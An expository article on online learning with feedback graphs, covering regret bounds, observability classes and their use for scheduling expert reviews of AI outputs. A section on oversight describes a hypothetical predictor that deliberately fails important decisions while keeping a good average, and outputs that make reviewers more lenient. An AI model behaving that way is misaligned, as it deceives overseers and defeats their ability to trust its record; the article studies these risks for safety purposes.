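# Online learning with feedback graphs: when checking one output reveals the losses of related outputs

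## Feedback between one revealed loss and all of them

Online learning with feedback graphs is a model of repeated decisions in machine learning theory. In every round, a learner picks one of K actions and suffers a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad that action was in that round. A graph over the actions specifies which actions' losses each choice reveals. Two older problems are the extreme cases of this model. In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees every loss, while in the multi-armed bandit problem it sees only the loss of the action it chose. Mannor and Shamir (2011) proposed the model, which also covers the cases in between, in *From Bandits to Experts*.

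The actions can be advertisements, medical treatments or stocks. They can also be types of output from an AI model, which is a useful application when experts don't have time to check every output. A review is then an expert check that reveals an output's loss, and an edge in the graph means that checking one output also reveals the loss of another. The theorems concern abstract actions, so any figure for model outputs is calculated from a theorem and is not a finding about models.

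### Rounds, losses and regret

Before the first round an adversary fills in a table with a loss ℓ_t(i) for every round t and every action i. The learner never sees the table as a whole. Then, for T rounds:

1. The learner sets a probability for each action and draws one action, I_t, accordingly.
2. It suffers the loss ℓ_t(I_t).
3. It observes some of the round's losses. Which ones depends on the type of feedback.

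The numbers in the table can take any values between 0 and 1. They need not come from a fixed distribution, and an action that did well for a thousand rounds can start to do badly. This assumption is pessimistic, but it covers cases where past losses are poor predictors of future ones. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of spam filtering, where spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

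Since the losses can be arbitrarily bad, the learner's total loss alone is a poor measure of its skill. The theory uses regret, the gap between that total and the total of the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_1(I_1) + \ell_2(I_2) + \dots + \ell_T(I_T)\big] - \min_{i}\big[\ell_1(i) + \ell_2(i) + \dots + \ell_T(i)\big]$$

The expectation averages over the learner's random draws. If the best action loses 3,000 over 10,000 rounds and the learner loses 3,250 on average, the regret is 250, or 0.025 per round. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T is learning in the sense that its average loss per round approaches that of the best action, though even the best action may have a high loss. The minimax regret is the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible table, so it measures the difficulty of the problem rather than the quality of one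 algorithm.

An adversary who fixes the table in advance is called oblivious. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the definition is awkward when the adversary reacts to the learner. If the learner had stuck to one action throughout, the losses might have been different, so the comparison in the formula no longer describes anything that could have happened.

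The learner has to randomise even against an oblivious adversary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show how to defeat any deterministic rule. An adversary who knows the rule can simulate it and set the losses in advance. In rounds where the rule picks action 1, action 2 gets loss 0 and all the others get loss 1. In the remaining rounds, action 1 gets loss 0 and all the others get loss 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round, for a total of T over T rounds. In each round either action 1 or action 2 has loss 0, so one of the two has a total loss of at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. Randomising prevents this because the adversary can know the learner's probabilities without knowing which action will be drawn.

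### The two extremes

When the learner sees all K losses after each round (full information), the standard algorithm is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It keeps a running total L(i) of each action's losses and picks action i with probability proportional to e^(−ηL(i)). The learning rate η sets how strongly past losses affect the choice.

Suppose three actions have running loss totals of 2, 3 and 5, and η = 0.5. Their weights are e^(−1) = 0.368, e^(−1.5) = 0.223 and e^(−2.5) = 0.082. These sum to 0.673, so Hedge picks the actions with probabilities of 54.7, 33.1 and 12.2 percent. If it draws the first action and the round's losses are 1, 0 and 0.5, the totals become 3, 3 and 5.5, and the new probabilities are 43.7, 43.7 and 12.5 percent. The third action's probability rises slightly despite its loss of 0.5, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the totals.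 The update would be the same whichever action Hedge drew, because the learner sees all three losses.

The regret guarantee comes from following the sum of the weights, W. It starts at K, because every weight starts at 1. In each round W shrinks at least by the factor exp(−η × (Hedge's expected loss) + η²/2). At the end W is still no smaller than the weight of the best action alone, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that action's total loss. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

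$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}$$

The first term accounts for starting without knowing which actions are good, and it grows as η shrinks. The second accounts for reacting too sharply to single rounds. Setting η = √(2 ln K / T) balances them and gives a bound of √(2T ln K). For 12 actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.022 and the regret is at most 223. Doubling the number of actions to 24 raises the bound only to 252. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) stresses that the number of actions enters the bound only through its logarithm.

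No algorithm can improve on Hedge's bound by more than a constant factor. If every loss is a fair coin flip, every learner loses T/2 on average, while the best of the K actions loses roughly √(½ T ln K) less than that when K and T are large. This gap is half of Hedge's bound, so the minimax regret under full information is of order √(T ln K).

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. The usual algorithm, Exp3, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of observing it and enters zero for all the other actions. This method, called importance weighting, makes each estimate correct on average but adds variance. If the learner picks an action with probability 1/50, the estimate for that action is zero in about 49 rounds out of 50 and fifty times its actual loss in the other.

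The variance of the loss estimates weakens Hedge's regret bound. The second term of the bound contains the sum over actions of (probability × squared loss), which is at most 1 when the losses are the true ones. With importance-weighted estimates, the expected square of each estimate is the squared loss divided by the action's probability, so the probabilities cancel and the expected sum can reach K. The bound becomes ln K/η + ηKT/2, and the best choice of η gives √(2KT ln K), which is the guarantee that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state for Exp3. They also prove that no learner can keep its regret below √(KT)/20 against every table. According to Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, the lower bound of order √(KT) dates from the 1990s, but an algorithm that matches it, without the extra factor √(ln K), arrived only in 2009.

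Regret over T rounds grows as √(T ln K) under full information and as √(KT) under bandit feedback. To bring its average regret per round down to ε, the learner therefore needs about ln K/ε² rounds under full information and K/ε² under bandit feedback. The gap widens quickly as K grows. With 12 actions and ε = 0.05, the learner needs roughly 1,000 rounds under full information and 4,800 under bandit feedback, ignoring constants.

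### A graph in between

Many real problems fit neither extreme. Mannor and Shamir start with the example of web advertising, where a site shows a visitor one ad and observes only whether the visitor clicked on it. If the visitor clicked on an ad for a holiday package in Hawaii, a similar Hawaii ad would probably have worked too, whereas a click on an ad for running shoes is no sign of interest in wheelchair accessories. Their second example is a network of sensors with overlapping coverage, where a reading from one sensor gives some information about what its neighbours would have recorded.

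A feedback graph is a directed graph with the actions as its nodes. An edge from i to j means that choosing i reveals the loss of j. If every action has an edge to every action, including itself, the learner has full information. If each action has an edge only to itself, the learner has bandit feedback. The direction of the edges can matter. In *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, Valko (2016) gives the example of a shop that infers a customer's interest in memory cards and tripods from their interest in a video camera. Interest in a tripod is much weaker evidence of interest in the camera.

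In this model, the learner incurs only the loss of the action it chooses, however many other losses that choice reveals.

In the ad example, a click on one ad makes a click on the second likely but doesn't reveal the second ad's loss. Mannor and Shamir's model allows for this. An edge in their graph gives only an estimate of the loss, which is right on average and never exceeds some size b, and the regret bound is multiplied by b. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) and most work since let an edge reveal the exact loss, which makes the theory cleaner. When a reviewer judges one output and infers the verdict on a similar one, the feedback is usually closer to Mannor and Shamir's model.

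### Two graphs with twelve outputs

A handful of terms describe the shape of a graph. Two small examples, each with 12 outputs, are enough to show how they differ.

Graph A has three groups of four outputs, such as four wordings of each of three answers. Choosing any output reveals the losses of all four outputs in its group and nothing about the other groups. Graph B has one hub output joined to 11 others in both directions. Choosing the hub reveals all 12 losses, while choosing any other output reveals only its own loss and the hub's.

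- A self-loop is an edge from an action to itself, so that choosing the action reveals its own loss. Every output in both graphs has one.
- The out-neighbourhood of an action is the set of actions whose losses it reveals, and its in-neighbourhood is the set of actions that reveal *its* loss. An action with a self-loop belongs to both.
- An independent set is a set of actions with no edge between any two of them. The size of the largest one is the independence number, α.
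- A dominating set is a set of actions whose out-neighbourhoods together cover the whole graph. The size of the smallest one is the domination number.
- A clique is a set of actions that all reveal one another. A clique partition divides all the actions into cliques, and the clique-partition number is the smallest number of cliques that will do.

| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses revealed by one choice | 4 | 12 (hub) or 2 (any other) |
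| Independence number α | 3 (one output per group) | 11 (all but the hub) |
| Domination number | 3 (one output per group) | 1 (the hub) |
| Clique-partition number | 3 (the groups) | 11 (the hub with one other output, and ten singles) |

On graph A, the learner observes an output's loss whenever it picks any output in the same group, so importance weighting divides by the probability of the whole group. The sum that was at most 1 under full information and at most K under bandit feedback becomes a sum of (probability of the output) / (probability of its group). These fractions add up to 1 within each of the three groups, so the sum is at most 3 whatever the learner's probabilities are. This 3, which is α, replaces K, and the regret is of order √(αT ln K).

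For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, this regret bound is about 273, compared with 546 under bandit feedback, from √(KT ln K), and 158 under full information. Knowing which of the 12 outputs belong together therefore halves the bound compared with treating them all as unrelated.

The halving slightly overstates the improvement, because the 546 still contains the logarithm that the 2009 result removed. Without it, the bandit figure is √(KT), about 346. The graph figure also falls, to about 268, under a bound of order √(αT(1 + ln(K/α))) that Eldowa and colleagues prove for graphs whose edges run both ways. *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, He and Zhang, 2023) studies the structure of graph A, separate groups whose members reveal one another. It shows that the minimax regret is of order √(T Σ ln(m + 1)), where the sum runs over the groups and m is the size of each.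 This formula gives about 220 for graph A, 288 for 12 groups of one and 160 for one group of 12. Because it covers all three cases, it is probably the fairest basis for a comparison, and by this formula the grouping lowers regret by about a quarter compared with 12 groups of one. All of these figures leave out constant factors that are unknown or differ between bounds, so their ranking is more reliable than their ratios.

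In graph B, a single choice can reveal every loss, but the independence number is 11, so √(αT ln K) is about 523, hardly below the bandit figure of 546. Mannor and Shamir discuss almost the same graph (in theirs the other actions reveal only themselves) and conclude that the "super-action" gives no real help. The learner suffers the hub's loss each time it uses the hub. If the hub is a bad output, each use can add up to a full point of loss, and if the learner chooses only among the other 11, it faces a bandit problem again. Kocák and Carpentier (2023), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, show that using the hub to observe the other losses can still be worthwhile in short games, where T is well below α³, which for graph B is 1,331 rounds.

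In both graphs the clique-partition number equals α, but the two can differ widely. Suppose 12 outputs are in a line, and checking one reveals its own loss and the losses of all those after it. Every pair then has an edge, so α is 1. But no two outputs reveal each other, so the only cliques are single outputs and the clique-partition number is 12. For directed graphs like this one, Mannor and Shamir could prove only a bound that depends on the clique-partition number, and they conjectured that α was the wrong measure. Alon and colleagues later showed that it was the right one by proving a regret of order √(αT), up to logarithmic factors, for a wide class of directed graphs that includes all those with a self-loop at every action. Guarantees that shrink when the best action's total loss is small still depended on the clique-partition number until October 2026, when *Near-Optimal First-Order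 Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with α.

The difference also appears in simulation. Mannor and Shamir linked 300 actions at random, gave one of them a 3/4 chance of a reward per round and the others 1/2, and ran 30,000 rounds. They compared Exp3 with two algorithms of their own, one that first splits the graph into cliques and one whose guarantee depends on α. All three did about equally well when there were few links. The α-based algorithm did noticeably better than the clique-based one with an intermediate number of links, but only slightly better when nearly all pairs were linked. Theory predicts the largest gap for random graphs of intermediate density, because their α grows only like the logarithm of the number of actions, while their clique-partition number is nearly proportional to it.

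For 12 outputs, these numbers are easy to find by hand. For large graphs, computing α or the clique-partition number exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Mannor and Shamir avoid computing α by running several copies of their α-based algorithm in parallel, each tuned to a different guess at α, and using a bandit algorithm to choose among the copies. This introduces an extra logarithmic factor in the regret.

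## Setting up an oversight problem as a feedback graph

Theorems about feedback graphs take the actions and edges as given. Anyone applying them to a model's outputs has to choose both, and this choice can affect the attainable regret more than the algorithm does.

### Actions that recur

Regret compares the learner with the best single action over all T rounds, so every action has to be available in every round. The actions therefore have to be more general than an answer to a particular question, because the next user will ask something else.

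Suppose a model drafts replies to patients' questions about their medicines, and pharmacists have time to review only some of them. The actions could be types of answer, such as a direct answer, a quotation from the leaflet or a referral to a doctor. They could also be policies, meaning rules that turn any question into a reply, such as 12 sets of instructions to the same model. Or they could be versions of the model. In each case, an action's loss in a round is the loss of the reply it would have produced to that round's question.

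Policies have the practical advantage that if two of them give the same reply to a question, one review reveals the loss of both, and nobody has to judge whether the replies are similar enough. The drawback is that the edges then differ from question to question. With model versions, the best action in hindsight is the version that the operator should have deployed, but switching between versions may have downsides that the losses don't include.

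A longer list of actions makes the comparison more demanding, and the added difficulty of learning depends on the feedback. Including a thirteenth policy adds little difficulty if reviews of the other 12 reveal its loss, and more if they don't.

An expert also has to be able to review the output in one sitting. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) assume that people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. They construct an algorithm that learns from feedback on small parts of a task, and its regret still grows more slowly than T. So for long outputs, it may be natural to define each action as a way of doing one step.

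### Who reveals what

The edges depend on when a review happens. The table gives four common arrangements for K outputs.

| When a review happens | Actions | Edges | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the learner uses an output | The K outputs | From each output to itself and to any output whose loss the same review reveals | √T |
| When the learner pays for one | 2K: a reviewed and an unreviewed copy of each output | From reviewed copies only, to both copies of every output whose loss the review reveals | T^(2/3) |
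| Whenever the learner withholds an output (apple tasting) | Withhold and release | From "withhold" to both actions | √T |
| Only through a special revealing action | The K outputs and the revealing action | From the revealing action to every action | T^(2/3) |

The last column follows from a theorem by Alon and colleagues and leaves out logarithms and the effect of the graph's size. Regret grows at the faster rate when some action doesn't reveal its own loss and at least one other action doesn't reveal it either.

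**Reviewing every output used.** Graphs A and B above are of this type. The self-loops are correct only if a review can establish the loss, which it can't when the action changes what there is to see. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who stands in one of K places each day and receives a report of all the crimes that took place. If there was no crime where the officer stood, the officer can't tell whether anyone had planned one. A filter that blocks suspicious requests can have the same problem, in which case blocking should have no self-loop.

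The cost of reviews can be modeled by giving each output two copies, one reviewed and one unreviewed, which increases graph A from 12 actions to 24. Choosing a reviewed copy reveals the losses of both copies of all four outputs in its group, while choosing an unreviewed copy reveals nothing. If a review costs c, the reviewed copy's loss is the output's loss plus c. Dividing all losses by 1 + c keeps them between 0 and 1.

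The best single action in hindsight is now always an unreviewed copy, so the learner's regret includes all its review costs. At c = 0.1, reviewing the output in all 10,000 rounds adds 1,000 to the regret in the original units, compared with a bound of about 270 for graph A without review costs.

*A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) describes a more flexible model, which Seldin and colleagues introduced. In each round the learner uses one action, picks any set of actions to observe and pays for each observation. For 12 outputs, a graph with a node for every combination of used action and observed set would need 12 × 2^12 = 49,152 nodes, so it makes more sense to treat paid observation as a separate model.

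A separate fee for each check makes it expensive to compare outputs with similar average losses. Suppose the losses come from fixed distributions and two outputs differ by Δ in average loss. The learner needs a number of checks proportional to 1/Δ² to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit problem, each check of the worse output adds only Δ to the regret, so the total is proportional to 1/Δ. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) points out that a fee doesn't shrink with Δ. For Δ = 0.01 and a fee of 0.1 per check, the regret from the worse output would be around 100 and the fees around 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

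In Alon and colleagues' version of **apple tasting**, a seller tastes every apple they discard and none that they ship. The loss is 1 for discarding a good apple or shipping a rotten one. Whether the apple is good determines the loss of both actions, so discarding it reveals both losses and shipping it reveals neither. The pharmacists' problem has this form if they read every draft the system holds back and none that it sends.

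The edges can also run the other way. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it, and compares this to a company that learns about applicants by interviewing them. If patients report bad replies and nobody reads the withheld drafts, then releasing is the action that reveals the losses. Finding out which version applies requires looking at the actual workflow.

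Devale and colleagues also let the learner choose which item to take next, as a reviewer with a backlog can. The learner competes with the best rule in a class, such as "release if the score is above a cutoff". Over n items, its regret is of order √(nd), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. For cutoffs, d is 1. When an adversary picks the order, the bound depends instead on the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for cutoffs on a continuous score.

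The pharmacists could instead take a revealing action by reviewing all 12 candidate replies together while the patient goes without an answer, at a fixed loss of 1. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) distinguishes this from label-efficient prediction, where the learner takes an ordinary action and can also ask to see all the losses. In that problem the patient still gets a reply, so the review doesn't affect them. Using the revealing action m times can add as much as m to the regret, whereas in label-efficient prediction the only constraint is the number of requests.

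### Checking an output without using it

When the experts review every output the learner uses, or when the learner pays for a reviewed copy, the learner has to use an output to get it reviewed. This is often unnecessary with model outputs, since the system can send one draft to the patient and another to the pharmacist. It's also undesirable when the draft that most needs checking might be harmful.

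*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Avner, Mannor and Shamir, 2012) introduced a model in which the learner makes two separate choices in each round. It uses one action, whose loss it may not see, and queries one action, whose loss it sees but doesn't suffer. The motivating example is a radio that transmits on one channel and senses another.

Separating the two choices doesn't improve the worst-case regret, which remains at least of order √(KT), because the learner still has to tell apart actions with nearly equal losses from at most T observations.

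Letting the learner query a different action from the one it uses helps a lot when only a few actions are good. The variance of the loss estimates depends on the sum of p/q over all actions, where p is the probability of using an action and q is the probability of querying it. If the learner has to query the action it uses, then q = p and the sum is K, the number of actions. Avner and colleagues show that the sum is smallest when q is proportional to √p. Suppose the learner uses one of 12 actions with probability 0.89 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Querying the first action 46 percent of the time and each of the others about 4.9 percent of the time reduces the sum from 12 to 4.2.

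If the average losses differ by fixed amounts, the improvement is larger still. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits*, give an algorithm whose regret in this case is of order K/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the second best. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, whereas regret in a standard bandit problem grows with the logarithm of T. For 12 outputs and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 120, ignoring constants. The same algorithm keeps the √(KT) guarantee if the losses are adversarial, so an operator doesn't have to know in advance which case applies.

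It would be a mistake to express this problem as a feedback graph in which every pair (output used, output reviewed) is an action, because the theorem of Alon and colleagues would put that graph in the T^(2/3) class, although the true rate is √(KT). The theorem gives the slower rate because it has to cover cases in which every action that reveals a given loss has a high loss itself. Here the learner can always review a doubtful output while using a good one.

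If the experts do all their reviewing before deployment, the losses during testing don't matter, so regret is the wrong measure. The task is then to identify the best action with as few reviews as possible. *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (2025) studies this problem on the same kinds of graph.

### Average loss and single disasters

Regret is a sum over many rounds, so a regret of 250 over 10,000 rounds may come from 10,000 slightly worse choices or from 250 complete failures.

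The scale of the losses can make a regret bound uninformative. Suppose the worst possible reply does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. If it has a loss of 1, an ordinary mistake has a loss of 0.001. A regret bound of 268 then permits 268 of the worst replies, and it's useless for ordinary mistakes because 10,000 of them add up to a loss of only 10.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when good average behaviour is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference in expected utility that a single output can make, including its later consequences. The latency is k, meaning that developers can train the system on all the data up to step t before it makes the decision at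 step t + k. The goal is to come within order ρk√T of the total utility that an aligned model would achieve over T steps.

Over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants, this gap is 100ρ if the system retrains after every decision. If retraining takes 50 decisions, the gap is 5,000ρ, which is half of what the system could lose by making the worst choice every time. So a guarantee like this is useful only when the system can retrain before it does too much damage.

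Christiano argues that online training, meaning training that continues during deployment, makes it unnecessary to anticipate every input. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as it trains on the new cases, and the total loss from adapting is small if each decision matters little. Standard training has a provable regret bound of this form only when the loss is convex, which isn't true for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice. He also doesn't regard low-stakes settings as safe in themselves, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

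The guarantee may not hold once training stops. Good average performance during training is not evidence of how the system will perform on inputs it never saw. Christiano acknowledges that a system deployed after training could perform arbitrarily badly until it has learned from corrective data, and that such correction is generally impossible after a catastrophic failure.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build an argument for the safety of a particular system on the low-stakes condition. The system is an AI agent that does research in a sealed datacentre. Its developers train it through debate, in which two models argue about whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The argument makes four claims:

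1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. At such a point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below some level ε during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate an error rate of ε.

Regret bounds support the third claim. Debate evaluates every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the models every k steps. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible and ask how many errors it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. Resetting the datacentre regularly limits how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate. The third claim fails in a high-stakes setting, because a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome before the developers retrain the models. The developers would then need some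 other assurance that the model isn't behaving well only during training. Buhl and colleagues don't think that anyone can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind, even for the low-stakes case.

In terms of the four arrangements, this system reviews every used output, with simulated judges in place of scarce experts, so it depends heavily on the quality of the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debate as an online learning problem in which the learner sees only the judge's verdicts and never the true answers. They construct problems that a learner can solve with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but in which k wrong verdicts lead to on the order of dk mistakes. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes. So a regret bound calculated from the reviewers' verdicts may be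 a much weaker guarantee about true losses than it seems.

Even if every verdict is correct, a system can have a good average and still fail on everything important. Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that is far better than people at forecasting some trivial detail. Its gains on that detail offset its losses on important decisions that it deliberately gets wrong, so its overall record stays as good as a human's. The case is artificial, but it shows why the losses have to reflect how much each decision matters. Rare failures are a problem even when they aren't deliberate. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare but very harmful events, and a search for the inputs that trigger them may miss some.

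*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum with a product. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. A system with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a high average payoff, but its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is about 0.005 percent.

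The learner in this model never sees the payoffs. It can ask a mentor what to do, and it can assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for another input close to it. This assumption resembles an edge between similar outputs. Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, the learner's total added risk relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero.

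Regret is a reasonable target for recurring mistakes that the operator can correct. For outputs that could cause irreversible harm, it seems best to use a separate rule, such as a review before every release, instead of making them compete for reviews based on their average loss.

### Losses that react to earlier choices

The definition of regret so far assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses in advance. In practice, users learn what a system lets through, attackers adapt, and reviewers may become stricter after a bad week.

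Ordinary regret can be zero even when the operator's choices caused all of the loss. Suppose an operator chooses between a lenient and a strict filter in each round. Using the lenient one invites abuse that causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whichever filter is then in place. An operator who is always lenient loses 1 in every round after the first. The strict filter would also have lost 1 in each of those rounds, so the ordinary regret is zero. The total loss would have been zero if the operator had been strict from the start.

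Policy regret corrects for this by comparing the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had used one action all along. In the example it is T − 1. Feng and Loh analyse policy regret under graph feedback. If the losses can depend on the entire history, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. If they depend only on a fixed number of recent choices, the rates are as follows, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the graph:

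| Graph class | Fixed table of losses | Losses that react to recent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of every used output, apple tasting | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Paid reviews, revealing action | T^(2/3) | at most T^(3/4) |

For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, T^(2/3) is 464 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. The algorithm behind these rates divides the rounds into batches, sticks to one action throughout each batch and learns from the batch's average loss. After the first few rounds of a batch, the losses match those the learner would have seen if it had always used that action. However, batching means the learner makes fewer separate choices. More reviewing doesn't restore the √T rate. Feng and Loh prove that T^(2/3) is unavoidable, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the learner sees every loss and the losses depend only on its current and previous choices.

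Low policy regret isn't always desirable, because the reviewers also react to the agent's outputs. An output that makes reviewers more lenient lowers later measured losses, and policy regret counts this as an improvement. Christiano's essay distinguishes a guarantee that takes the scoring of outputs as fixed from one that lets the scoring depend on what the agent did. It describes the first as typically easier to obtain and apparently more useful for controlling AI.

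A milder kind of dependence arises when the losses are fixed but every change of action adds 1 to the loss. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, give replacing a deployed model as an example. They show that regret still grows as √T if, in every pair of actions, one reveals the losses of both. Otherwise, provided that each action's loss is revealed by some action, regret grows as γ^(1/3)T^(2/3), where γ is the domination number. The second rate applies to graph A because outputs from different groups don't reveal each other's losses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with γ = 3 and 10,000 rounds this rate gives about 670, compared with 173 from √(αT) without switching costs.

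Apple tasting keeps the √T rate, even though the learner must switch to withholding to find out that releasing has become worse. The algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues releases by default and, in each round, starts a probe with a small probability κ. During a probe, it withholds for as long as withholding has a lower total loss than releasing since the probe began. Compared with releasing throughout, a completed probe adds at most one unit of loss and two switches. The regret is of order κT + 1/κ, which is lowest at κ = 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, a system that is releasing its outputs would therefore start a probe about once every 100 rounds.

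## Reading the attainable regret off the graph

The rates √T and T^(2/3) quoted so far come from a theorem that Alon and colleagues proved in 2015. It sorts all feedback graphs into three classes, and the class determines how fast the minimax regret grows with the number of rounds. The class depends only on the graph, so an operator can work out the rate before anyone has reviewed any outputs.

### Three classes of graphs

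An action is observable if at least one choice reveals its loss. It is strongly observable if it has a self-loop or if every other action reveals its loss. An observable action that meets neither condition is weakly observable. A graph is strongly observable if all its actions are, weakly observable if all its actions are observable but at least one is only weakly so, and unobservable if at least one action is not observable.

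For a fixed graph that the learner knows in advance, and for T ≥ K³, the minimax regret is of the following order, up to logarithmic factors:

- √(αT) if the graph is strongly observable
- δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) if the graph is weakly observable
- T if the graph is unobservable

The independence number α does not depend on the direction of the edges. The weak domination number δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal every weakly observable action.

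A graph is strongly observable exactly when, for every pair of actions, playing only those two reveals both of their losses. This suggests why strongly observable graphs allow a better rate. Late in the game, the learner is comparing a few actions that all look good, and in a strongly observable graph it can compare them by playing only those actions. In a weakly observable graph, some comparisons require playing a third action, which may be much worse.

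The same division appears in partial monitoring, a more general theory in which each action reveals some function of a hidden outcome. Apart from trivial and hopeless cases, finite partial monitoring games have regret of order √T or T^(2/3). The √T rate requires "local observability", meaning that the feedback from two neighbouring actions is enough to estimate the difference between their losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that in feedback graphs this is equivalent to strong observability. Alon and colleagues show how to translate a graph into a partial monitoring game when every loss is 0 or 1. The hidden outcome is then the full list of losses, so 12 outputs need 2^12 = 4,096 outcomes. The graph is easier to work with, and the theorem for graphs also shows how regret depends on α and δ.

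The table gives values calculated from the theorem for the arrangements described earlier, with 12 outputs and 10,000 rounds. The values omit constants and logarithms.

| Graph | Class | Number that matters | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | strong | α = 1 | 100 |
| Full information without self-loops | strong | α = 1 | 100 |
| Bandit feedback | strong | α = 12 | 346 |
| Star with self-loops: a hub reveals everything, the others only themselves | strong | α = 11 | 332 |
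| Apple tasting (2 actions) | strong | α = 1 | 100 |
| 12 outputs and a revealing action | weak | δ = 1 | 464 |
| Reviewed and unreviewed copies of graph A (24 actions) | weak | δ = 3 | 669 |

For the last graph, the condition T ≥ K³ requires 13,824 rounds. Falling short of that matters little, because the upper bound for weakly observable graphs requires only K³ ln K/δ² rounds, about 4,900 here, and the lower bound holds for every T.

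The police officer's problem is full information without self-loops, so the learner sees the loss of every action except the one it chose. Alon and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 5√(T ln K), so hiding the chosen action's loss changes the regret only by a constant factor. The change is this small because the graph passes the pair test, since each of any two actions reveals the other's loss.

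Apple tasting and the revealing action are in different classes, although in both, one action reveals every loss and the rest reveal nothing. Apple tasting has only one other action, which counts as strongly observable because the revealing action is the only alternative to it and reveals its loss. If the pharmacists instead choose between sending draft 1, sending draft 2, and withholding both to read them, sending one draft doesn't reveal the loss of either. The drafts are then no longer strongly observable, and the regret rate changes from √T to T^(2/3).

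Small changes elsewhere can have the same effect. Suppose there are 12 outputs with full information, and one output loses its self-loop and one of the edges into it from another output. Ten outputs still reveal its loss, but it is now only weakly observable, and the figure for 10,000 rounds rises from 100 to 464. In the star with self-loops, deleting the self-loop of any output other than the hub is enough to make that output weakly observable.

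Alon and colleagues write that removing at most two edges can turn any strongly observable graph into a weakly observable one. This fails for the bandit graph, where only an output's self-loop reveals its loss, so deleting a self-loop makes the graph unobservable. It also fails when there are only two outputs, because no graph on two outputs is weakly observable.

It is therefore important for anyone setting up reviews to check that the self-loops are real. Suppose pharmacists can judge 11 of the 12 types of reply on sight, but can judge a referral to a doctor only if they have also seen the direct answer. That one missing self-loop puts the whole problem in the T^(2/3) class. The operator can restore √T regret by dropping referrals from the list, if it is acceptable never to learn whether they were the best choice.

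### Why no learner can do better

Each rate has a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The proofs use loss tables designed to exploit a particular gap in the feedback. These tables also help us judge whether a real problem is likely to be as hard as the theorem allows.

In an **unobservable graph**, the loss of at least one action is never revealed, whichever action the learner chooses. An adversary can flip a coin once to set this unseen action's loss to 0 in every round or 1 in every round, and give every other action a loss of ½. If the learner chooses the unseen action M times in T rounds, its regret is M/2 when that action is bad and (T − M)/2 when it is good. The average is T/4 whatever M is, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can avoid this, so the operator must either arrange for some review to cover that type of output or stop offering it as an option.

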